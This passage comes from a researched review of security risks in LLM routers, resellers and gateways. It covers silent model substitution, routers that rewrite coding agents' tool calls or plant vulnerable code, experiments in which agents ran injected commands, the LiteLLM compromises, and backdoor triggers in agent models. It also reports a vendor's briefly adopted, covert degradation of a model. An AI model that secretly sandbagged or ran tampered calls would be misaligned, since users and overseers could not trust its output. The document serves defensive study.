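Some of these matches are consistent with a reseller cutting its costs. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for a "GPT-4o-mini" whose answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. But in four of the 11 mismatches, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. Either these resellers use whatever model is available, or the fingerprinting confuses related models. On six endpoints whose models the team knew, LLMmap was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged endpoints that served the model they advertised 3% of the time. At that rate, false positives would account for fewer than one of the 11 mismatches, but that test covered only three of the eight claimed models.

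Two services offering GPT-5 matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, yet their scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition were only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5's. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3% when the team ran it directly. GLM-4-9B alone could hardly have come so close to GPT-5, so the services may have mixed models, or the fingerprint may be wrong.

The largest loss of accuracy occurred in a model that passed the fingerprint check. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or cut the model's reasoning to save money. That would break the resellers' promise without substituting another model. The near-identical drops could also mean that all three bought access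 from the same supplier.

Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match is evidence of substitution but does not prove it, and that it shows nothing about the operator's intent. They do not extend their results to the 14 services they did not test. Resellers can change suppliers without notice, so even the three tested services may behave differently now.

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues compared their 20 routers' answers with official ones for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and found differences at nine of the routers. In the worst case, Opus 5 got 41% of the questions right through a router and all of them right through Anthropic. Six of the nine still differed when the team repeated the test. The team does not call this substitution, because hidden instructions or changed settings can also lower scores.

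Paying more does not reliably protect users from getting a different model. Wu and colleagues found differences at seven of ten cheap routers and two of the ten others, though chance might explain the gap (*p* = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and lost accuracy.

### When official services switch models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both answered with a model other than the one the user selected. They disclosed the practice, though sometimes only after users had noticed.

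When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the name in ChatGPT referred to several models and a router that chose among them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's launch post described the router and that its system card, the safety document published with a model, listed the variants. A reply from the smallest variant was therefore not a substitution.

The next month, ChatGPT began sending sensitive or emotional messages to stricter models, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. It did not notify users of the switch, according to the news site The Decoder. After GPT-4o's users reacted strongly, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that each switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A user in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, later quoted a "Used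 GPT-5" note under such replies.

In February 2026, a subscriber to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, noticed that it had become slower and felt different, turned on logging, and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The log appears in the forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that Codex sends traffic that looks like risky security work to the less capable model, and that this can catch legitimate work. At first, only a test version of the command-line program told users about the switch, and OpenAI promised notices in its other programs within days. For direct API requests, OpenAI returns an error called `cyber_policy` instead of switching models. An error is easier for an agent to handle safely, because the agent can stop before it runs a tool call from a model its developer did not choose.

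Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is harder to classify. According to its system card, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic would make the model less effective on requests for help with frontier AI development by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying light fine-tuning, without users seeing it. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Changing the prompt does not replace the model, but a fine-tuned variant is a substitute under the definition of Cai and colleagues. Comparing the service with a reference endpoint could not have exposed the practice, because Anthropic's own service was the reference.

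The disclosure was one paragraph in 319 pages, and it gave users no way to know which of their answers were affected. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics called the policy "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic apologised and reversed it the day after the release.

When safety checks flag a request to a Fable model, the request now falls back visibly to an Opus model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, its apps show a notice, label the response with the model that answered, and stay on Opus until the user switches back. API developers must opt in to fallback. The checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a web page that an agent opens can change which model makes its next tool call.

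There is less evidence about mainstream intermediaries. During an outage in July 2026, GitHub (2026) told users on its status page that it was rerouting traffic for GPT-5.3 Codex, but did not say whether the traffic was going to another host or another model. According to *Perplexity AI Silent Model Substitution*, a post on remio's company blog, the search service Perplexity sometimes used a fallback model while displaying the name of the model the user had picked, and Perplexity's chief executive blamed a bug.

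Users have made similar accusations against the code editor Cursor, on weaker evidence. In *Are You Getting the Model You Paid For?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user replied that Claude Haiku 4.5 had called itself Sonnet 3.5 even when reached directly through Anthropic, so the name a model gives itself proves little. In a small test, Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models at OpenAI and detected no difference in tool choice for any of them.

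### How substitution changes tool calls

The reseller audit measured answers to questions, while Wang and colleagues measured which tools models choose. They wrote 20 requests, each with several tools that could do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar event, and sampled each model 50 times per request. For each sample, they recorded which tool the model called, or that the call was missing or malformed. Among 36 open-weight models, all 630 pairs differed by more than chance, while comparing a model with itself showed no such difference. Nine OpenAI models also all differed from one another. In a smaller test with 12 models, the differences remained after the tool names were replaced with random strings.

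These differences can be small. The study's distance *T* adds up the squared differences between two models' tool frequencies over *K* requests and divides by *K*<sup>2</sup>. If the models differ on every request by a share δ of calls that go to one tool instead of another, then

*T* = 2δ<sup>2</sup> / *K*

For models from different families, *T* averaged about 0.0015, or a δ of about 12%. Within most families, *T* was about 0.0007, or a δ of about 8%. Sampling noise accounts for part of both figures. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini gave a *T* of 0.000064, or a δ of 2.5% if that test also used 20 requests. A customer who received the cheaper model would usually have seen it choose the same tool as GPT-4o. But any of the tools would have done the job, so the study could not measure how often a substitute picks a wrong one.

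Experiments with disclosed model swaps show some effects on longer tasks. *Agents that Matter* (2026) replaced the models behind agents in a team working on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft. Changing one agent's model usually moved the success rate by only a few points. Llama-3.2-3B was an exception because agents using it produced almost no useful actions.

Models also differ in whether they read a tool's results. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a chemistry simulator on 158 problems and had to retrieve its report. Three GPT models often didn't open the report and answered from an output file they had designed themselves, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did this. The models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the difference.

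Call syntax differs between model families, so a host that swaps models but keeps the old parser may return tool calls as text or lose them. If the host also changes the parser, these errors would not be there to reveal the swap. According to *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks* (2026), Llama models write a single call and Mistral models write a list of calls. This suggests that a substitute model could make more or fewer calls at once, but there seem to be no published measurements of how substitution affects the number of parallel calls or their arguments.

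A router or reseller's endpoint can refuse more or fewer requests than the official model. In the second round of tests by Wu and colleagues, one router's "Claude Opus 5" refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while Anthropic's own service refused one. Zhang and colleagues found that some resellers' endpoints gave more harmful answers than the official model to the same attack, and others gave less harmful ones. For an agent, a refusal usually means a missing tool call. When a request to Fable is blocked, the API returns a success code and the stop reason "refusal", according to Anthropic's billing guide, so an agent that checks only for another tool call could mistake the refusal for the end of the task.

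The tests by Wu and colleagues also suggest a possible link between altered answers and forbidden tool calls. The nine routers whose answers differed from the official ones included all four that returned tool calls when the setting forbade them, and a fifth that returned calls to an undeclared search tool. If the two problems were unrelated, an overlap this complete would occur about once in 120 times. Substitution is only one possible explanation. One of the five routers appears to wrap requests in a coding agent's instructions, which could have caused both problems. Also, a single router returned 24 of the 32 calls.

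## Routers that rewrite tool calls

A router can also use the claimed model but change its answer before returning it, for example by swapping the package name in the lodash command.

### How permission to read becomes power to change

The argument that any router could do this has three premises.

According to Luo and colleagues, the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and Continue all act on tool calls without checking where they came from. Liu and colleagues built a research proxy that altered calls on their way to four agents (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw) and sent 1,000 requests through each agent for each kind of attack. Crosley (2026) reports in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a detailed summary of their paper, that the altered call arrived in a valid format in 100% of cases, or 99.6% when the proxy swapped a package name. These figures show only that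 the agents could read the altered calls. A permission prompt or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach) might still have stopped the action.

The user gives the router access to the whole request, because the router needs the model's name to choose a host, and that name is in the same message as everything else.

A router can write every part of a tool call itself, so nothing in the response proves that the call came from the model. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the agent and the model.

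The router therefore decides what the agent runs. The user agreed to let it read and forward messages but not to edit them, and the agent cannot tell an edited call from one forwarded unchanged. Luo and colleagues call this the response-path integrity gap. The gap exists even at an honest router, because the operator could still edit calls. Only measurement can show how many operators do.

The conclusion doesn't hold if any of the premises is false. An agent is less likely to run whatever arrives if a person reads and approves every call. Connecting directly to the host removes the router that could read the traffic, and a signature from the host would let the agent check that the call came from there.

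Operators may have milder motives than theft. *VeriRouter* (2026), a design for routers whose choices a customer can verify, considers operators that cut their own costs, favour affiliated models or insert sponsored content. For a coding agent, sponsored content could mean replacing the library the model chose with one from a paying company. The software would still work, and the developer might never learn that the operator was paid to make the switch.

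### What a router can change

Tampering with a response takes several forms, which leave different traces. The table applies them to the call that installs lodash.

| Change | What the agent receives | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced call | A different call and no lodash call | The build stays broken, at least until the model tries again |
| Added call | The lodash call and another one | The agent's log has more calls than the host's |
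| Altered argument | The same tool, with a different package in the command | The argument differs from the one in the host's log |
| Changed finish reason | The lodash call with the wrong finish reason | The agent stops early or repeats an action |

All of these changes can pass a schema check. Counting calls would reveal an added call but not an altered argument. The most direct evidence in either case is the host's record of what it sent, which a router's customer usually doesn't have.

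A router can add a tool call even when the model made none. Luo and colleagues point out that it can insert one into a response in which the model refused to act. The agent then does what the model refused to do, and someone who reads only the agent's log would blame the model.

A router can also alter the code an agent writes, because coding agents' tools for writing and editing files take the new contents as an argument. Altering this argument changes the program the developer is building, so the harm may appear months later, on the computers of people who have never used an agent.

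A router can make any of these changes harder to notice by limiting when it makes them or by adjusting the text around them.

### A survey of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues measured how often routers rewrite tool calls. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

According to Crosley, the team opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent in a sandbox. The agent worked on randomly selected tasks, some from the benchmark TerminalBench 2.0, that led to realistic shell commands, package installations and file changes. The team ran every returned tool call and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. An analysis agent then sorted the suspicious cases into harmless rewriting, possible malice and confirmed malice. A router counted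 as injecting malicious code only if it had changed a returned call into a command or dependency under an attacker's control.

The team also planted bait in the traffic, including canary credentials for Amazon's cloud service (AWS) and the private key of a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency ether. Canary credentials are working keys that their owner monitors for any use.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
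|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two routers that acted only under certain conditions are among the eight free ones that injected code. The wallet held less than $50. A router can misuse a credential without changing any tool call, so the 17 routers in that row show the risk of letting an operator read the traffic.

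Some press reports have misstated these figures. Live Bitcoin News' *LLM Routers Are Stealing Crypto* reports that 26 routers injected code and drained wallets, a number that seems to come from adding the nine that injected code to the 17 that used credentials. Crosley's first version, written from the abstract alone, counted all 17 as paid routers, but he has since corrected it. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* gives the correct counts.

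The survey found injection in 3.6% of paid routers and 2% of free ones, but that 3.6% is a single router. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.1% to 18% for paid routers and 1% to 4% for free ones, so the survey can't show whether injection is more common among paid or free routers.

Nine could be too low for this sample, since other routers may inject code only under conditions that the tests didn't meet. It could also overstate the number of dishonest operators. Many cheap routers buy their access from other routers, so one dishonest supplier could make several of its resellers appear to inject code.

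The sample covers the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran one of two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues mention OpenRouter, LiteLLM and the gateways of large cloud companies as background but did not test them. Their 2% figure therefore doesn't measure the risk from a company's internal gateway or an established commercial router. But someone who picks a free router from a public list runs a real risk of getting a hostile one.

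### A survey that found none

In the autumn of 2026, Wu and colleagues checked responses from their 20 routers for injected content and confirmed none in 3,332 responses. They asked 50 ordinary questions about code and setup for each combination of router and model. Software flagged answers with lookalike package names, unexpected web addresses, risky commands or encoded text, and the researchers then read them in context.

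Responses from the same router are not independent, because a router that injects code may alter many of them. If they were independent, finding no injections in 3,332 responses would put the injection rate for such questions below about 0.09%, with 95% confidence. Counting routers instead of responses gives a weaker result. If one in 28 routers of this kind injected code, as among the paid routers studied by Liu and colleagues, a sample of 20 would contain no such router about half the time.

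The tests also differed in that Liu and colleagues ran an agent that installed packages and handled credentials, while Wu and colleagues sent single questions and ran nothing that came back. Wu and colleagues' test would therefore miss a router that alters only the traffic of working agents. They also chose services with English interfaces that accept credit cards or PayPal, which probably excludes many of the sellers in the earlier sample. They warn against pooling the two sets of results, and their finding is compatible with the attacks that the earlier survey found.

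### Four coding agents and 400 malicious calls

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu and colleagues used their own router to test whether anything would stop an altered call once it reached a developer's project. Neither survey tested this.

The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 in each of four groups: running malicious code, adding bugs, stealing private data, and bringing in malicious dependencies. Of these, 277 were shell commands, and the rest created or edited files. The tasks were three real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from open-source projects on GitHub.

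To separate the effect of tampering from chance, the researchers recorded an ordinary run of each task, then replayed the model's responses, changing one at a randomly chosen step. They tried each malicious call once on each task, for a total of 1,200 runs for each combination of agent and type of tampering.

The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, all with permission to act without asking. The tampering included replacing the response, adding a tool call and regenerating the whole answer. No agent blocked a malicious call in any of the 16 combinations.

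In one run, Claude Code was fixing a false alarm in SQLFluff, a program that checks database code. It had read the relevant rule and its tests when the router replaced the next response with a command to download and run a script. The agent ran the command, even though it was unrelated to the bug.

The result of exactly zero is not very surprising, because these agents do not check where a call comes from and were set to run calls without asking anyone. The experiment confirms that the agents run any valid call they receive, but it does not estimate how often an attack on a more cautious user would succeed.

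Fu and colleagues then tried stricter settings, including Claude Code's planning mode, which is supposed to be read-only, and modes in Codex and Cursor that review actions automatically. These blocked nothing either. Claude Code imposes the read-only rule through the prompt, so the rule can influence what the model writes but not a call that the router adds afterwards. According to the study, the automatic reviews failed because the agent sends its review requests through the same router.

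The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, which asks a person to approve actions, because they wanted to measure automated behaviour. The experiment therefore doesn't show that human approval fails. It also counts a call as blocked only if the agent refuses to run it, so a sandbox that let a command run but prevented harm would not count as blocking it.

Fu and colleagues tested whether developers could notice that something was wrong with the work. They ran Claude Code with four models and compared task success with and without a replaced response.

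| Model | Fall in task success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.91 |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 7.27 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 7.28 |

The runs also took between 0.30 and 2.13 more steps on average. The agent usually recovered because the router changed only one response and the model could resume work on the bug at the next step.

Few developers would detect even the larger drops in success rate. If an agent normally solves half its tasks, its owner would need to run roughly 700 tasks with the router and another 700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of seven percentage points. By then, a hostile command would have had plenty of time to cause harm. The figures for these drops come from only three tasks, and losing a step might hurt performance more on harder or longer ones.

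Fu and colleagues also tested allowlists and separate reviewers, which stopped some of the calls but far from all.

### Patches that pass the tests

Most of the commands in that experiment were unrelated to fixing a bug, so someone reading the log could have spotted them. Luo and colleagues instead tested changes that look like part of the work. Their router altered an edit to the program so that the code still worked but contained a security hole.

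The researchers used bug reports from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. They ran each repaired program through the project's public tests, which show whether the bug is gone, and through a security check hidden from the developer. Of 18 bug reports, 12 allowed the kind of change the researchers wanted to make, which gave 60 cases across five models.

The larger experiment used 100 problems per model from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. The table shows the results of both experiments. The rate of failed security checks covers all the Django cases, but only the APPS solutions that passed the public tests.

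| | Django: passed public tests | Django: failed hidden check | APPS: passed public tests | APPS: failed hidden check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest router | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Router alters the request | 53.3% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Router alters the response | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% |

The first figure is 61.0% in the paper's text, instead of 58.1%. With either figure, tampering with the response lowered the pass rate on the public tests by less than ten percentage points, while security check failures rose more than sixfold.

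Luo and colleagues say the public tests still passed for the 69.0% of altered patches that failed the security check. This can't be right, because their table shows that only 51.7% of the altered patches passed those tests. The share that both passed the tests and failed the security check is between 21% and 52%. This is still a large effect, since at most 10.5% of patches in honest runs could have done both. The Django sample is small and each case ran once, and the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 57.6% to 77.4% for the rate of failed security checks.

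The result is clearer on APPS, where about 62% of all altered solutions both passed the public tests and had the planted weakness, compared with none of the honest solutions.

Altering the request worked less well than altering the response, because the router has to get the model to write the flawed code instead of inserting it directly. On APPS, altering the request never succeeded.

The researchers repeated one Django case with the ordinary version of Claude Code. The task was to correct Django's text escaping, which makes a visitor's input safe to display on a web page. The router changed one line so that the page would show some input unescaped, which lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers. With all five models, the unit tests passed and the agent reported a verified fix.

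Luo and colleagues count the diff, the list of changed lines that developers review, among the signals that look the same in honest and altered runs. That seems too strong, because the altered line is part of the patch and a reviewer who knows this kind of flaw could catch it. Luo and colleagues themselves say that a monitor that reads the edits can flag some of them. Passing tests, however, are no evidence against tampering, because the tests check whether the code works, and the router's change didn't break it.

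### Beyond coding

Luo and colleagues also ran two benchmarks that have no coding tasks. On the Agent Security Bench, which has agents in ten kinds of job, altering the response made the agent take the attacker's action in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for direct prompt injection. They say the comparison is uneven, because prompt injection works only if the model follows instructions that its developers trained it to resist, and a router can alter the response without the model following any such instructions.

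The attack redirected Claude Opus 4.6 in 61.9% of tasks and the other four models in 94% to 99%. This gap suggests that the model still has some influence after the router changes a call, possibly because the altered call appears in the agent's next request, where the model can object to it or undo it. A router that also edits requests could hide the altered call from the model.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, the attack succeeded in 72.5% of cases. The user's own task still succeeded in 50.3% of cases, compared with 11.4% under prompt injection. With no attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 87.2% of user tasks, so users would be more likely to notice something wrong here than in the coding experiments.

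### Contracts, reputation and tests

Companies already hand their email and payroll to outside firms they cannot check, and depend on contracts, reputation and audits to keep those firms honest. Developers can vet routers in the same way. Luo and colleagues are right that this does not close the gap, since even a router that follows every rule is still able to rewrite tool calls. But a developer choosing a router mostly wants to know how likely it is to do so, and vetting can lower that risk a good deal. An identifiable company with large customers and a legal address has much more to lose from injecting code than an anonymous seller on a marketplace.

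Crosley similarly advises developers to connect directly to the model's provider where they can, and otherwise to choose a router they have some outside reason to trust, such as a known team, a contract or a jurisdiction where they could enforce one. He does not count marketplace reviews as such a reason. The experiments support him, since reviewers can judge price and speed but would rarely notice an altered call. Liu and colleagues add, "Paid access improves service stability, but it does not prove tool-call integrity."

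A contract deters tampering only if the customer could prove a breach. Proof requires the original tool call, but the customer usually sees only the version the router passes on. A useful contract would therefore give the customer access to the host's records. Honest operators also need evidence. Xie and colleagues note that customers cannot distinguish an operator running audited code from one that merely asks for trust, unless the operator can prove what its machines are running.

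A buyer's contract also covers only the first router. Crosley repeats an example from Liu and colleagues in which a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao. The reseller gets its access from a larger aggregator, which sends the requests through OpenRouter to the host. The developer configured only the reseller's address and cannot see the rest of the path. Any of these companies can alter the call, and according to Help Net Security the others would not detect it. Wu and colleagues add that a buyer may be able to tell from the final response that something went wrong, but not which intermediary caused it. A buyer can make the contract more useful by asking for a list of every company on the path and a promise not to add others.

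Testing a router before using it can miss tampering. A router that alters one call in 1,000 at random has a 37% chance of passing a test of 1,000 calls, and one that alters calls only under conditions absent from the test will always pass. Liu and colleagues conclude that "no fixed-length client test can guarantee that the router is benign". Testing can still catch simpler attacks. Seven of the nine routers that injected code in their survey had no hidden conditions that the team could find, so a developer who ran a similar sandboxed agent for a while would have had a fair chance of exposing them.

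For now, choosing the operator carefully is probably the most useful precaution for a developer who needs a router. It takes one decision and avoids the part of the market where researchers found injected code. But vetting is mainly a check on the operator's intentions, and an honest company can still lose control of its software, as LiteLLM's developers did in March 2026 when attackers published malicious versions of it. It can also unknowingly send customers' traffic through a leaked key or a poorly secured router further along the path.

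## Compromised gateways and hostile hosts

An attacker who breaks into a gateway that companies already use gains the same control over their traffic as one who sets up a router and waits for customers, including the ability to rewrite tool calls. LiteLLM is an attractive target because many companies run it on their own servers as a single gateway to all their models. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it has data on. Such a gateway can hold the company's keys for every model provider, and it handles every prompt and response. In 2026, attackers twice got malicious code into LiteLLM's releases, and researchers found several ways to break into gateways running the genuine program.

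### The malicious packages of March

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository for Python software. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Both versions had malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. The code appears to have searched the machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to an address resembling LiteLLM's own.

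The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process, and its source code on GitHub contained no malicious code. LiteLLM believes they got in through Trivy, a security scanner that it ran on its own code. Liu and colleagues attribute the incident to dependency confusion, a trick that makes an installer fetch an attacker's package in place of the intended one. Crosley notes the disagreement and relies on reporting that attackers stole a PyPI publishing token through Trivy, which fits LiteLLM's account.

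Companies that used the official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were unaffected because the image locks each component to an exact version. Other people had LiteLLM only because an agent framework they used installed it automatically. Ofonagoro (August 2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

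### Ways into a genuine gateway

Between June and October, researchers published several flaws in LiteLLM itself, most of which required only an ordinary account on the gateway. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes how an ordinary user could become an administrator and run code on the server. According to Crosley, another flaw let any user make the gateway send its provider keys to an address the user chose. The security company Check Point found two more that would let any account holder take over the gateway, as Palmer (2026) reports in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*.

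Attackers could exploit one flaw without an account. LiteLLM can connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and Shriki found that this part of the program let in callers without a valid key. An intruder could then run any tool that the gateway offered to all its users. The intruder doesn't need to rewrite anything, because the call goes straight to the tool. Since it doesn't pass through a model, it never appears in an agent's log. Wiz saw attackers use the flaw against its decoy servers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

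An attacker could take over some gateways without exploiting a software flaw. Wiz found 3,074 gateways on the open internet, and 9.6% of them (about 295) accepted either the default master key or no key, which let any visitor act as the administrator.

Attackers have mostly wanted things they can sell. Microsoft (2026) investigated activity against a LiteLLM gateway and two other AI systems, and found attackers seeking credentials, lasting access and computing power in all three. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports sustained attacks on decoy AI services, with tools adapted to each service's inner workings.

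### The release of 21 October

The second malicious release came from LiteLLM's own release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May, a configuration file in one of LiteLLM's public code repositories exposed the master key to an internal platform for running coding agents. The team quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key.

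The team had given the platform a GitHub access token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights. On 10 October, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the token, which gave access to every LiteLLM repository. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to model providers.

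A LiteLLM release normally needs approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week, the team had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang add that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

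The malicious LiteLLM version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. The Docker images, which had been safe in March, were also malicious, and LiteLLM finished removing them at 14:20. The affected images included those labelled `latest` and `main-stable`, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), so a server that automatically fetched the newest version would have received the malware.

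LiteLLM had begun signing its Docker images after the March incident. This did not help, because its own release system built and signed the malicious version, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges in its incident reports. The signature correctly showed where the release came from.

The malware started with every Python program on the machine, even those that didn't use LiteLLM. According to KIberblick, it collected the provider keys in the gateway's database, along with cloud credentials, browser passwords and much else, and installed a backdoor. LiteLLM says the malware also loaded tools for running code remotely.

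*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is unknown because one company's automated systems can download a package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

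Each of the flaws had a fix by the time researchers described it, so they threatened companies that were slow to update. The malicious releases were a danger to companies that updated at once, since both were gone within three hours. A company that installs security fixes promptly but waits a few days before taking other releases would probably have avoided most of the danger.

### Stolen keys and possible rewriting

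These accounts show that attackers stole credentials and ran their own code on machines with LiteLLM installed, but none reports a rewritten tool call. Code running on a gateway could also change responses, as a dishonest router operator can. Liu and colleagues present the March incident as an example of tool-call tampering at scale, but according to Crosley's summary they mean that every call passing through was open to rewriting, not that anyone saw altered calls. AI Beat (2026) describes a similar scenario from Obsidian Security, again a possibility rather than an incident, in which an attacker who controls the gateway adds tool calls to the responses that Claude Code receives.

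The lack of reports of altered tool calls is fairly weak evidence that none occurred. The published investigations focus on how the malware got in and what it stole. To find an altered call, an investigator would have to compare the host's record of a response with the agent's, and many companies probably don't keep both.

Attackers also had good reasons to stop at stealing keys. A stolen key is useful immediately and from any computer. To rewrite calls, an attacker must stay unnoticed on the gateway and learn enough about the agents behind it to choose a plausible command. The October backdoor would still have given an attacker time to do this on any gateway whose owner only removed the package. The owner of an infected gateway should therefore replace the keys and also review the commands its agents ran during the infection.

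### Decoys that drew real agents

A router can also become dangerous when its operator buys or borrows access from someone less careful. Liu and colleagues ran two studies of how this happens, and Crosley describes both, drawing on the full paper.

In the first study, the researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Strangers ran 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 through it, including traffic from more than seven Codex sessions. The traffic from at least one session contained several other credentials. The researchers often couldn't tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or someone further along a chain had used the key.

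The owner of a leaked key may be able to read traffic that other people send with it, but OpenAI still generates the responses. In the second study, the researchers could also change the responses. They set up deliberately vulnerable routers on 20 domains and routers with weak passwords on 20 internet addresses. These decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, though many of the attempts were probably routine scanning. Other operators then began sending real agents' traffic through the decoys.

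The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens. The traffic came from 440 Codex sessions across 398 projects or machines and exposed 99 credentials. The agent could run shell commands in all 440 sessions, and in 401 of them (91%) it was already doing so without asking for approval. A hostile operator could have changed a command in any of those 401 sessions and had it run, without waiting until the user wasn't looking.

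The 91% figure comes from people whose traffic passed through badly secured routers, so it probably overstates how often ordinary developers switch off approval. Some of these users may have been attackers themselves. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an attacker who was building a scanner to find exposed LiteLLM gateways and accidentally sent a Codex session through a decoy, with the agent on its most permissive setting. Other users may well have paid a reseller for access without knowing where it sent their requests.

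### Chains of routers

The second study shows how a weak router can end up on a path the customer believes is safe. An honest first router doesn't protect the customer, because it can't detect that a later router altered the response.

Suppose an attacker controls router *i* with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. The probability *P* that the attacker controls at least one router on the path satisfies

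max *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *P* ≤ Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

If a reseller has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control, its supplier 1%, and the company that supplies that supplier 0.1%, the chance that an attacker controls at least one of them is between 5% and 6.1%. Replacing the last two with perfectly secure routers would still leave it at 5%. A chain is therefore at best as safe as its weakest member, and usually a little less safe. The range of 5% to 6.1% holds even if the risks are related, for example because two routers run the same flawed version of LiteLLM.

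Weak routers near the host can do the most damage. One that supplies ten resellers can alter tool calls for all their customers, and switching between those resellers does not protect a customer.

### What a host can change

Connecting directly to a host removes the routers, but the model still runs on someone else's computer. Some developers connect their agents to hosts they know almost nothing about, often to get free or uncensored models. Security Arsenal, a security company, describes a decoy host that received a real coding agent's session, including the conversation and lists of the developer's files and every tool the agent could run. The decoy's operator triggered none of the tools, but could have returned a call to any of them.

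Besides writing such a call itself, a host can get the model to produce one, in ways that are harder to notice.

The simplest method is for the host to add hidden instructions to the prompt. In the lodash example, the host could tell the model to prefer a certain supplier's packages. Unlike instructions planted in a README file, the hidden text exists only on the host, so the agent's log would show an ordinary request followed by an odd choice of package.

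The host can also alter the chat template. A template is code that runs on every request, so an altered one can change some prompts and leave the rest alone. The missing marker in Kimi K2's prompts shows how much harm a small change to the prompt can do. Altering the template doesn't change the weights, so comparing the host's weights with the published ones would not reveal it.

Finally, the host can serve modified weights. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists saved model weights and prompt templates among the parts of an agent's software that an attacker can corrupt before anyone runs it. An honest host can therefore download a corrupted model and serve it without knowing it.

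### Backdoored agent models

A backdoored model behaves normally until something in its input, called the trigger, switches it to harmful behaviour. Let *o* be what the agent sees and *t* the trigger. The model then follows

π(*o*) = π<sup>†</sup>(*o*) if *t* is in *o*, and π<sup>\*</sup>(*o*) otherwise,

where π<sup>†</sup> is the harmful behaviour and π<sup>\*</sup> the normal one. A tester who never happens to send the trigger sees only π<sup>\*</sup>, regardless of how many requests the test includes.

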